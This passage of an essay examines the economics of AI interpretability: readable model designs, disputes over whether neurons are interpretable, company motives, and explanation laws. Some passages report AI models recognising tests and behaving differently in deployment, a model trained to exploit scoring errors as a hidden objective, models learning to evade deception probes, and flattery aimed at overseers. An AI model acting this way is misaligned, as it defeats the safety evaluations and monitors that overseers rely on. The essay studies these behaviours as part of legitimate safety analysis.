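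Part of the penalty comes from hardware. AI chips multiply full blocks of numbers quickly but gain little speed when zeros are scattered through them, so better chips or software might reduce the penalty. Even a tenfold improvement would leave a sparse model 10 to 100 times as expensive as its rivals. The researchers also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that the readable sparse model could help explain the ordinary one. If that works at scale, a company could pay for one sparse model for research and sell the ordinary one.

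Concept-bottleneck models, which answer from scores on named concepts, seem to lose much less performance, at least on narrow tasks. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper from academic researchers, Sun and colleagues built text classifiers of this type that were about as accurate as ordinary ones. But sorting reviews into positive and negative is much easier than writing them, and no fixed list of concepts covers everything a model might need to write about. Designers therefore tend to add a second channel for information the named concepts leave out. A wider channel preserves more performance but lets more of the reasoning bypass the concepts that people can read.

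In February 2026, the startup Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model of this type with 8 billion parameters. The company says the model reaches about 90 percent of the capability of existing models with less training data, but this figure depends on which models and tests it chose for comparison. If the figure is right, the performance penalty is far smaller than for weight sparsity but still large for a company that competes on performance. In the two-lab example, a readable design remained viable only if it reduced performance by less than about 1.2 percent, and a 10 percent reduction would cost a lab 30 percent of its revenue.

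### Cammarata's claim that neurons are readable

Both the autoencoder and the sparse models are ways to work around polysemantic neurons, which seem to serve several unrelated functions. The usual explanation for these neurons was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts because those concepts rarely occur together.

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, challenged that explanation, which he had helped to establish while at OpenAI. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers mistook ordinary generalisation for arbitrary packing. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and round shapes suppress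 it.

He calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. A neuron learns one thing early in training and then branches out into related things. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think it had two unrelated functions.

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the model with the same size and training data, but with later architectural improvements that engineers had adopted to help deep networks learn. He now finds 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The safety tax here may have been zero or even negative, since engineers wanted these changes anyway. This fits Rudin's suggestion that a readable model may exist among the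 good ones. But InceptionV1 is an image-recognition model from 2014, so the result doesn't show whether the same is true of language models.

The essay gives two widely quoted figures for language models. About 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure in Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI. He also did a preliminary audit of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A pole is one end of a neuron's range, since a neuron can take strongly negative or strongly positive values. In that audit, roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

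The 1.7 and 90 percent figures come from different tests. In 2023, a language model wrote a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and then used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each word. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. The 2026 audit tested whether a pole's responses had one main theme. A neuron could pass the 2026 test and fail the 2023 one, because a person may see what a neuron is about without being able to predict its value on every word. The blogger thezvi makes the same point in *I Can See Everything*, his survey of the reactions, and says the jump from 1.7 to 90 percent was not like-for-like.

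A better comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata returned to it and now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 4 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the rise from 1.7 percent. But both the standard and the tools have changed, and the figure doesn't separate their effects.

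Counting poles also makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If 90 percent of poles have one main role, and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles meet that standard in only 81 percent of neurons. In some of those neurons, the two poles would still have different roles.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on his choices, including how far down he looks into a neuron's weaker responses. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether these count as one job or several is a matter of judgement. The auditing tool also made mistakes, such as assigning the Titanic neuron some "unrelated jobs" because it checked only the preceding text and did not account for the neuron often predicting the word "boat". In small samples that he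 examined more closely, counting only strong responses, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97 percent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He advises readers to treat any single score as a rough indication.

### Nanda's objections and the technical paper

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*). He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

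Hyperdimensional, a newsletter, uses an invented example to support Cammarata, but the example also shows why the definition matters. In it, a neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, which seem unrelated until someone notices that all of them come from Italy. That could be a real discovery, but a clever enough person, or a language model told to find a common thread, can connect almost any five things. The explanation is useful only if it also predicts how the neuron will respond to text that nobody used to come up with it.

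Nanda's other worry, reported by the Hindustan Times, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. This worry would remain even if every neuron had one clear meaning, because a full list of those meanings would not show what the neurons do together. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but take part in a dangerous plan when it fires with a neuron for socks. The 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, and a real computation may involve hundreds of neurons at once.

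Goodfire published the technical paper that Cammarata had promised on 10 November 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rather than the model in the headline, so it doesn't directly confirm the 90 percent figure. Cammarata is one of its five authors, and Goodfire's business depends on interpretability being useful. However, the paper uses tests that a bad explanation could fail, rather than relying on whether a neuron seems to have one theme.

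The team first switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations each time the model processed text, which raised its prediction error by 2.9 percent. Most of what the neurons contribute therefore comes from their strongest responses, which are also the easiest to describe. But on the curve assumed earlier for GPT-4, training with only a little over half as much computation would raise error by the same amount. And if 100,000 neurons were involved at some step, there would still be 7,800 left to explain.

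Next, the team looked at what makes each neuron fire and how other parts of the model use its output, and grouped these into distinct roles, or "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. This partly answers Nanda's objection about loose definitions, because the modes depend on connections inside the model as well as on what a reader thinks the texts have in common. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

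AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a plain-language description of each. To test the descriptions, the team gave them to a second model. Given only a neuron's description, this model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. It could also write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, the short chunks of text that models process. In the hardest test, the team switched a neuron off and then put back the values that the second model had predicted from the description. Where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.

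These results are much better evidence than a reader's impression that a neuron makes sense, but they still fall short of what a safety monitor would need. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and predictions based on its description are right 95 percent of the time, both when it fires and when it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, those predictions would flag 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires and 4,995 on which it doesn't. Fewer than 2 percent of the flags would be correct. A company can avoid this problem by measuring the neuron directly, but it would still have to know which neurons to watch.

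Researchers outside Goodfire have since found something similar with a different method. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic on 23 November, examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

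That supports Cammarata's view that many apparent jumbles have a simple explanation. But it is a narrower claim than his, because a neuron that never contributes two concepts at once could still contribute different ones at different times. The same study found that changing a fact the model knows usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still interpret them, but only by examining them together.

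### Why the price may be falling

If neurons are good units of study, a company can avoid the expense of training an autoencoder to find features. To interpret GPT-4 through features, OpenAI first had to train an autoencoder with 16 million of them, and it still left out much of what the model did. Neurons are already part of the model and leave nothing out, although people may misread them.

AI agents also make it cheaper to interpret a model. If an expert needs an hour, at $50, to work out what one neuron does, describing all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL would cost about $15 million. If an agent can do the same work for 10 cents a neuron, the cost falls to about $31,000, and even a model with 10 million neurons would cost only $1 million. These prices are hypothetical, but a saving of this kind would matter more to a small company or a university than to OpenAI, which could have afforded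 the experts.

Cammarata expects interpretability work to become easier as models grow. He reports that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and that each explanation helps constrain the ones around it. He trained the improved image model at sizes spanning a factor of 300, and it stayed broadly readable at every size. The smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. If this holds for language models, θ (the safety tax in Jensen and colleagues' model) would be low, and cheaper computing would be more likely to improve safety. Cammarata says his team found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but the detailed tests Tigges and colleagues describe come from a much smaller model.

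A cheaper method can also perform worse. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. Because the neurons already exist, nobody has to train a classifier or collect labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than trained classifiers. A company that already has labelled examples would gain little by switching, but one that needs to check for a new kind of misuse right away might well prefer a mediocre detector that is available immediately.

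The same study found that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use, tends to reuse functions that neurons already had. A company may therefore be able to describe a model's neurons once and use the descriptions for several products. It would have to start again whenever it trained a new model from scratch, as leading companies often do. Outsiders can describe the neurons of an open model such as Qwen and share the results, as Goodfire has done with an online atlas of neurons. Only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can do this for a closed model.

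Nearly all of these savings apply to studying finished models, the kind of interpretability that competition already threatened least. They barely reduce the cost of running a second model over every chain of thought, and they don't make up for the performance a developer gives up by keeping a readable design. They could even weaken the case for keeping a readable design if executives come to believe that their researchers can read the network directly. That belief would be wrong as long as researchers can say what most neurons do but not what thousands of them do together.

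## Why do AI companies fund interpretability research?

Studying finished models costs a leading developer little compared with its revenue, but a company interested only in profit would still want a return. Its researchers might find faults before customers do, or learn something that improves the next model. Their papers might attract good staff and reassure regulators. The founders may also simply want the work done.

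Delaney and colleagues examined such motives in their 2024 review of 80 safety papers. They divided safety research into 11 areas and judged how each might help a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators, and the usefulness of its products. These judgements are their own and aren't based on company budgets. They left out the values of founders and staff because they couldn't tell how those would affect the choice of research area and thought companies might care more about profit as the stakes rose.

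Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of the 17 papers in their interpretability category. (Elsewhere they give the total as 19, probably because they fixed an error in their paper search without updating the sentence that says 17. Anthropic's share would then be between 63 and 74 percent.) OpenAI and Google DeepMind hire from the same pool of researchers as Anthropic and face many of the same laws, so incentives common to all three can't explain why Anthropic published most of the papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's own values and history may explain it.

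### Finding faults

AI developers pay for some of the accidents caused by faults in their models, so they have a selfish reason to look for those faults. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public, lists 88 risks. The first, as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, is that Anthropic's models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and may do so again.

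Ordinary tests can miss such behaviour because a model that recognises a test may behave well during it and differently with a customer. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic called this "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety in a September draft, a month before the public filing. Anthropic's probe for test recognition in Claude Mythos Preview gave the company some idea of how far to trust its other results.

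The clearest evidence that interpretability tools can find a hidden fault comes from an Anthropic experiment. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. Because the successful teams had both kinds of access, the result doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

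A company should care how many faults an interpretability team finds that ordinary tests miss. Suppose ordinary tests find 80 of a model's 100 faults, and the team finds 50, including 40 that the tests also found. The team has added only 10. If each fault that reaches customers costs the company $1 million, the team saves it $10 million, even though the team can truthfully report finding 50 faults. The team becomes more valuable as models get better at recognising tests, because ordinary tests then find fewer faults.

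### Making the next model better

Interpretability might also help a company build more capable models. Delaney and colleagues expected this benefit to be indirect but possibly large, since engineers find it harder to improve a system they don't understand. Their example is a 2023 paper by Michael Poli and colleagues on Hyena, an architecture that drew on research into induction heads.

An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story mentions Dr Okafor and later reaches the word "Dr" again, the induction head makes "Okafor" a more likely next word. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each word a record of the word before it. The induction head finds the word whose record matches the current word and copies it. Anthropic researchers described this mechanism in 2021 and 2022, and argued that it might account for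 much of a model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

Poli and colleagues wanted a substitute for full attention that needed less compute. Earlier substitutes, such as linear attention, were often bad at looking things up in the text, which is what induction heads do. The team therefore tested designs on small recall tasks. For example, a tiny model might be given "A4 B7 C2", then "B", and have to output "7". The team could discard designs that failed without training a full language model.

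Hyena replaces attention with long filters, which blend information from many positions, and gates, which control how much of it passes through. With texts of about 2,000 tokens, it needed 20 percent less training computation to match the quality of an attention-based model. With about 64,000 tokens, the Hyena component ran 100 times as fast as optimised attention. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a LessWrong forum post by plex (2024), quotes the team crediting "evaluation on mechanistic interpretability benchmarks" and some simple design principles.

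A 20 percent saving on a $100 million training run would be $20 million. However, Poli and colleagues tested language models far smaller than the ones companies sell, a weakness shared by the H3 and HydraHead results. Also, Anthropic paid for much of the research on induction heads, but the benefit went to Hyena's designers, most of them at universities, who used the research for free. Hyena is therefore better evidence that interpretability can improve performance than that a company would fund it for that reason.

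More recent work uses interpretability during training, where a developer can more easily keep the benefit. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, looked for the patterns of internal activity that go with traits such as flattery or making things up. They found the pattern for flattery by comparing a model's activity when it was told to flatter with its activity when it was told not to. They could then use the pattern to pick out training examples likely to make a model more flattering before training on them. They also added the pattern artificially during training and removed it afterwards. Because the added pattern already pushed the model towards flattery, training changed the model's own parameters less in that direction, and the model learned less of the habit. Its general ability suffered little.

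These experiments used small open models, but their commercial appeal is clear. Customers don't want a model that invents facts, so a developer that can cheaply remove this behavior has a better product. The work is also safety research, because a model that gives users flattering answers may give an overseer the answers the overseer wants to hear.

Using interpretability tools to shape training can make them less reliable as safety tests. Suppose a developer trains a model until a probe for deception stops firing. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way the probe doesn't detect, and the probe can't distinguish the two. The developer could keep a second probe that it never uses in training, but that costs more and doesn't improve the product.

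AI models can predict patterns in DNA and proteins that people struggle to understand. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that interpretability could also turn some of those predictions into biological knowledge. That knowledge could be valuable, but the company would have to sell it or the interpretability tool to make money.

Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving mechanistic interpretability a lower priority, according to *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025). That would have been foolish if interpretability had clearly led to better models by then. The next month, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for more interpretability research. Both companies could read much of the same research, so they must have disagreed about what it would lead to or cared about it to different degrees.

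### Recruits, regulators and the public

Delaney and colleagues thought interpretability would do little for a company's reputation with customers, who mostly wouldn't notice it, but would help more with hiring, because technical people can recognise good interpretability work. Anthropic had revenue of $6.6 million per employee in the year to September 2026, according to Mint. An additional researcher wouldn't bring in that much, since most of the revenue depends on models and computers the company already has. Still, a few excellent recruits could easily repay the cost of some papers.

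A company may also use interpretability to train people who later do other work. Interpretability research teaches many of the skills that ordinary machine-learning engineering requires, and some commenters on LessWrong think this helps explain the number of young researchers in the field. One thought it also explained why companies offer interpretability internships. Another doubted that managers hire interpretability researchers in the hope that they will switch to product work. People might choose the field for the career prospects even if no company funds it to train them for other work.

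The public has become more aware of interpretability since the 2024 review. By autumn 2026, general newspapers were covering the argument between Cammarata and Nanda over what single neurons mean. Such coverage might help a company's image, but it doesn't necessarily affect which chatbot readers choose.

Regulators could give companies a reason to fund interpretability research or to avoid it. Several governments were considering rules that would require explanations of some AI decisions, which might lose business for a company that couldn't explain its models. But Delaney and colleagues point out that a company might also fear hastening regulation. A government can't sensibly require explanations that nobody knows how to produce. Once one developer shows how to produce them, the government can require them of every developer, including that one.

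Suppose a rule on explanations would cost a lab $200 million a year, and a breakthrough by its researchers raises the chance of such a rule from 20 to 50 percent. The breakthrough then costs the lab an expected $60 million a year. But if the lab's head start would let it take $300 million a year in business from slower rivals under the rule, the lab would gain a net $100 million a year from the rule, and the higher chance of it would be worth $30 million a year. A company far ahead in interpretability may therefore welcome a rule that its competitors oppose. Delaney and colleagues offer no evidence that any company has held back research for fear of regulation, though a company that had done so would be unlikely to disclose it.

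### What Anthropic's founders wanted, and what investors hear

Anthropic's founders cared about understanding models before the company had a product. When it raised $124 million in May 2021, it said it aimed to develop AI systems that people could better understand and control, according to the Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. One of the company's seven founders was Olah, whom Amodei calls the founder of mechanistic interpretability.

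In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in early 2025, Amodei said that interpretability had "no commercial value" for the first four years Anthropic worked on it, and that such value was only beginning to appear and still distant. He said Anthropic kept a team working on it throughout because understanding these models is "a public good that benefits everyone". Economists would expect companies to underfund a public good, since they can't charge everyone who benefits.

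Amodei had a reason to stress the sacrifice, because the interviewer had just put to him a cynic's view that Anthropic's mission was "all marketing", and pointing to an unprofitable research team is a good reply. His remark also does not rule out that the research helps with recruiting and reputation, which can be worth money even if nobody buys an interpretability product. And although he described the competition as fierce, Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023, so for about half of those four years it had no chatbot on the market that could lose customers to a rival's.

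The remark still fits the other evidence better than a purely commercial explanation does. Anthropic announced its interest in understanding models before it had customers, and it published most of the interpretability papers in Delaney and colleagues' count, while Google DeepMind and OpenAI, both richer, published few. If the main motive had been profit, those two companies would have had much the same reason to invest.

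By December 2025, Amodei was making a more commercial argument. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that he told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. The founders may have believed this all along, or they may have adopted the view once they had customers and it became useful.

Growth has let Anthropic act on its founders' convictions for a much smaller share of its revenue. According to Mint, that revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The hypothetical $50 million interpretability team would have cost more than the company's entire revenue in 2023, but only about 0.15 percent of its revenue in the 2026 period. Anthropic also has far more bills to pay. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* says the company reported $895.4 billion in contractual obligations in its amended prospectus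 of 2 November. The team might look less affordable if revenue fell while those payments continued.

A prospectus is useful evidence because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors. It is also a sales document, and its long list of warnings protects the company if things go wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that Anthropic tells investors it can't assure them it will achieve its stated purpose of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. This warning doesn't mean that the company has stopped trying, since its lawyers would probably have wanted it included anyway.

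The September draft was more specific about money. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and told investors that the returns on them were unclear. It also wrote that it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety. It did not disclose what it spent on safety research, but said it believed "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI. This is a weaker statement than Amodei's in 2025 because it describes an investment rather than a gift.

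Anthropic had reported separately, earlier in September, that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. That figure covers all safety research, not just interpretability, and leaves out salaries. Interpretability research may need many people and relatively few chips, in which case a share of computing power would understate what the company spends on it.

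In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi argues that the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wants to sound as much like a normal business as possible. He also reads the prospectus as a refusal to slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Anthropic will, however, let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for other companies to do the same. The example of the two labs would lead us to expect this difference, because evaluators cost a company some money and cause some inconvenience, while a slower pace would lose it customers to rivals.

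After the share sale, the founders could still overrule investors who wanted to cut research. They jointly own a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to Mint. Four of the seven founders can decide how to use it, and Olah has one of the seven votes on that decision. The arrangement protects interpretability research only as long as the founders want to keep it.

### Should companies publish the findings?

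Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had published all of its interpretability work so that others could benefit. Olah's account sounds more cautious: the company decides case by case whether to publish. Both could be true if every result had passed that review.

Publishing interpretability research lets other developers and outside researchers use the findings to look for faults in other models. It also lets them check the work, which is important because a plausible explanation of a neuron can easily be wrong. Delaney and colleagues saw relatively few problems with publishing interpretability research, compared with research on resisting attacks, which could teach attackers what to avoid.

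People who favour more secrecy worry that published results like Hyena could help every developer build more capable models, leading to dangerous AI before anyone knows how to control it. In one LessWrong debate, a critic of open publication argued that Anthropic deserved particular scrutiny because it published more interpretability research than anyone else and had never promised not to advance capabilities. He added that scientists can contribute to a weapon without meaning to, as early nuclear fission researchers did.

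His opponent replied that accidental improvements are rare. Thousands of people are already trying to make models more capable, so someone working on a different problem is unlikely to beat them by chance. He would hold back a particular result if he had strong reason to think it dangerous, but he thought general caution would slow interpretability more than it slowed capabilities. This seems right for most papers on what a neuron does, but it is less convincing for work like *Persona Vectors*, which aims to change how models learn.

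Commercial interest makes the dispute harder for outsiders to judge. A company that finds a way to train a better model has both safety and business reasons to keep it secret. If it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell which reason decided it. A company that publishes a commercially valuable result gives up an advantage, so publishing is better evidence that a company is acting in the public interest than secrecy is that it is being cautious.

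So far, leading companies have been willing to share at least the general research agenda. Sharkey and colleagues included people from two rival developers, universities and non-profit organisations. Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's studies of neurons in November 2026, after it had filed to sell shares. The companies may be more secretive about methods that improve their own training, but such secrecy would be difficult to observe.

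### Would the research drift towards performance?

A company can keep its interpretability team at full strength and still lose the part of the work that makes models safer. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies keep the research that pays.
2. The research that pays need not be the research that detects dangerous behaviour.
3. Therefore the interpretability research that companies keep will drift towards improving performance.

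A company's interpretability research can shift toward improving performance without anyone intending it. Suppose a company starts with 50 projects that could improve its models and 50 that could detect deception. Each year it renews 90 percent of the performance projects, because they have results to show, and 70 percent of the deception projects. After five years, about 30 performance projects and 8 deception projects remain. Almost four in five of the surviving projects are about performance, even though the company renewed most of its deception projects every year.

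AI companies sometimes fund research that doesn't pay, as Anthropic's first four years suggest. Research directors have favourite subjects, and a talented researcher may get money for a project that is hard to justify financially. Companies are more likely to keep only profitable research when they are short of money or their founders leave. A company that thinks ahead may also keep only what it expects to pay, but that could include some research on deception, which might pay well in five years. The drift toward profitable research would then be slower.

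The claim that profit and safety can diverge is easier to accept. A tool that reduces flattery may sell more subscriptions this month, while one that detects a model's plan to deceive its developers might find nothing for years, and customers would never know it had been running. Some research serves both profit and safety. The auditing teams, for example, were looking for a model that exploited errors in its scoring, a fault that a company would also want to fix for commercial reasons. The drift would most damage research on rare and severe faults, for which the company expects to bear only a small part of the harm.

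*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* argues more broadly that commercial incentives steer idealistic people towards AI safety work that also helps companies build more powerful systems. The writer, plex, compares interpretability with the American space programme, which took 4.4 percent of the federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon required much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, and plex suspects that this military use helps explain the budget. Similarly, AI companies might support interpretability because it reveals inefficiencies in their models, while the researchers believe they are working purely on safety.

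The analogy gives a possible motive, but the post has little evidence that companies acted on it. Its main example, Hyena, came from outside the leading AI companies. One commenter replied that, as far as he knew, interpretability had led to no major capability advance that wouldn't have happened anyway. He also warned against treating the paper that introduces a technique as proof that the technique is good. If interpretability hasn't improved models much, its usefulness can't be a major reason companies have funded it, unless they were hoping for later results.

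Another commenter thought that Olah's work had improved how a great many engineers think about neural networks, even if no one could point to a single product as evidence. That may well be true, but it supports plex's argument only weakly, because any one company has little reason to pay for a benefit that is hard to trace and spread across the whole industry.

A third person guessed, from personal experience and without giving figures, that the direct commercial case accounts for less than half of the funding for company researchers who work on preventing an AI takeover. Even if he is right, companies could still have a large indirect commercial motive, since they may value the same team for its effect on recruitment or on politicians.

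In a later note on the post, plex stood by the claim that interpretability could greatly increase capabilities, but acknowledged that commenters had offered other explanations for interpretability's popularity. One was that companies can easily judge the work because it resembles the engineering they already do. The sceptical commenter had similarly argued that interpretability appeals to researchers because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, while many other problems in AI safety involve years of confusion. He compared the field to someone looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

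Delaney and colleagues' count can't settle the matter, because it puts all interpretability papers from two and a half years into one category. A better test would sort each company's projects, including unpublished ones, by purpose and track them over time. If the share devoted to detecting dangerous behaviour fell most at the companies under the greatest financial pressure, plex's explanation would look stronger. If it fell just as much at universities, the streetlight effect would be the better explanation, and changing the companies' incentives would not bring the research back.

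## Will customers pay for systems that can be explained?

Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries where the ability to explain a decision is "at a premium". He told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more in interpretability themselves. He was describing a plan, partly to goad rivals, and reported no sales. Earlier that year, he had told the Council on Foreign Relations that interpretability's commercial value was still distant.

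Amodei argued that opacity keeps AI out of some markets. A bank may refuse to use a model because nobody can say how badly it might go wrong, and a few mistakes could be very expensive. He wrote that the law also blocks unexplainable models in other cases, such as mortgage decisions. If he is right, an interpretable system could win customers that a slightly more capable but opaque rival can't serve.

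The premium wouldn't have to be large. In the two-lab example, a lab keeps a readable design if the design is worth more than $400 million a year to the lab, and it already gets $150 million of that. Customers would have to supply the other $250 million, which is 2.5 percent of the lab's revenue. All customers could pay 2.5 percent more, or those who account for a tenth of the revenue could pay 25 percent more.

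Anthropic's sales don't show whether customers pay a premium for explainable systems. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 the year before. One group of customers spent about $900 for every $100 it had spent a year earlier. But customers chose Claude for its abilities, price and reputation together, so a model that wrote better code could produce the same figures.

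### Reasons for refusing a loan

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down an applicant to give the main specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Telling the applicant that their score was too low isn't enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

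A lender therefore can't lawfully have a chatbot make up a plausible reason. But the explanation can be very short. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender can name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how or why it counted against them.

Lenders can also choose how to pick the reasons they give for a denial. One accepted method compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and another with everyone who applied. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 15 for credit history. People who just passed average 30 and 22, so the applicant falls further short on income. All applicants average 32 and 30, so on that comparison the applicant falls further short on credit history. The lender could accurately list either reason first.

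Explaining a credit decision is easy with an ordinary scorecard, because the score is a sum of points for each input. With a neural network, a lender can use an attribution method, which estimates how much each input contributed to the output, often by changing the inputs and observing how the output changes. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, warned that such methods only approximate the model. It said that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. The warning was guidance, which the bureau can withdraw without changing the regulation.

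If regulators enforced that warning strictly, lenders would have a reason to pay for real interpretability. But they could comply more cheaply by letting a scorecard make the decision and using the language model for other work, such as answering applicants' questions. Amodei's "legal blocker" is therefore real for a lender that wants a language model to decide who gets a mortgage, but that lender may just choose a simpler model instead.

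### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems, including most credit scoring systems, for a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation must clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank that refused a loan might say that it used a credit score, that a short work history lowered the score most, and that an employee confirmed the refusal. It wouldn't have to trace the computation behind the score. An explanation written afterwards could satisfy the rule if it was accurate, and the Act contains no technical test for checking that.

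Separately from its rules for developers of general-purpose models, the Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. This may require much less than interpretability. For example, a farmer can interpret "70 percent chance of rain" without knowing how the forecasting model works, as long as someone has explained what the number means and how often such forecasts are wrong.

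Most of these rules had not yet taken effect in late 2026. The National Law Review reported that the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, and the duties for uses such as credit scoring now start in December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same list of high-risk uses, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

Europe's older data protection law, the GDPR, already applies. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to learn the procedure and principles that had actually produced the result. A copy of a complicated formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can find this out accurately without looking inside the model,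 for example by entering a higher income and running the model again.

American and European law both prohibit companies from inventing reasons for a model's decisions, but allow them to give accurate reasons worked out afterwards from its behaviour. These laws create demand for interpreting a model's internals only where outside experiments can't establish which factors mattered, or where a regulator refuses to accept such experiments.

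### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire, the startup where Cammarata works, sells interpretability directly. It raised $50 million in April 2025, less than a year after its founding, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). Anthropic reportedly invested only $1 million of that. In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). The valuation reflects investors' expectations, and the company's own announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, does not include revenue figures.

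Goodfire's main product is what it calls a "model design environment", software for examining a model, changing its behaviour and monitoring it in use. Its researchers also work inside customers' teams. The announcement names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, as partners. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Goodfire raises $150M Series B at $1.25B valuation to enhance AI interpretability* (2026) adds Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, which has used the technology to detect personal data in several languages. If the technology costs less than running a second language model, Rakuten could find it worth buying even if none of its customers asked for an explanation.

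Goodfire's machine-learning research agent costs $1,000 a month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with the company's technology chief. A thousand subscribers would bring in $12 million a year, about 1 percent of the company's February valuation, so investors must be counting on many more subscribers or much larger contracts.

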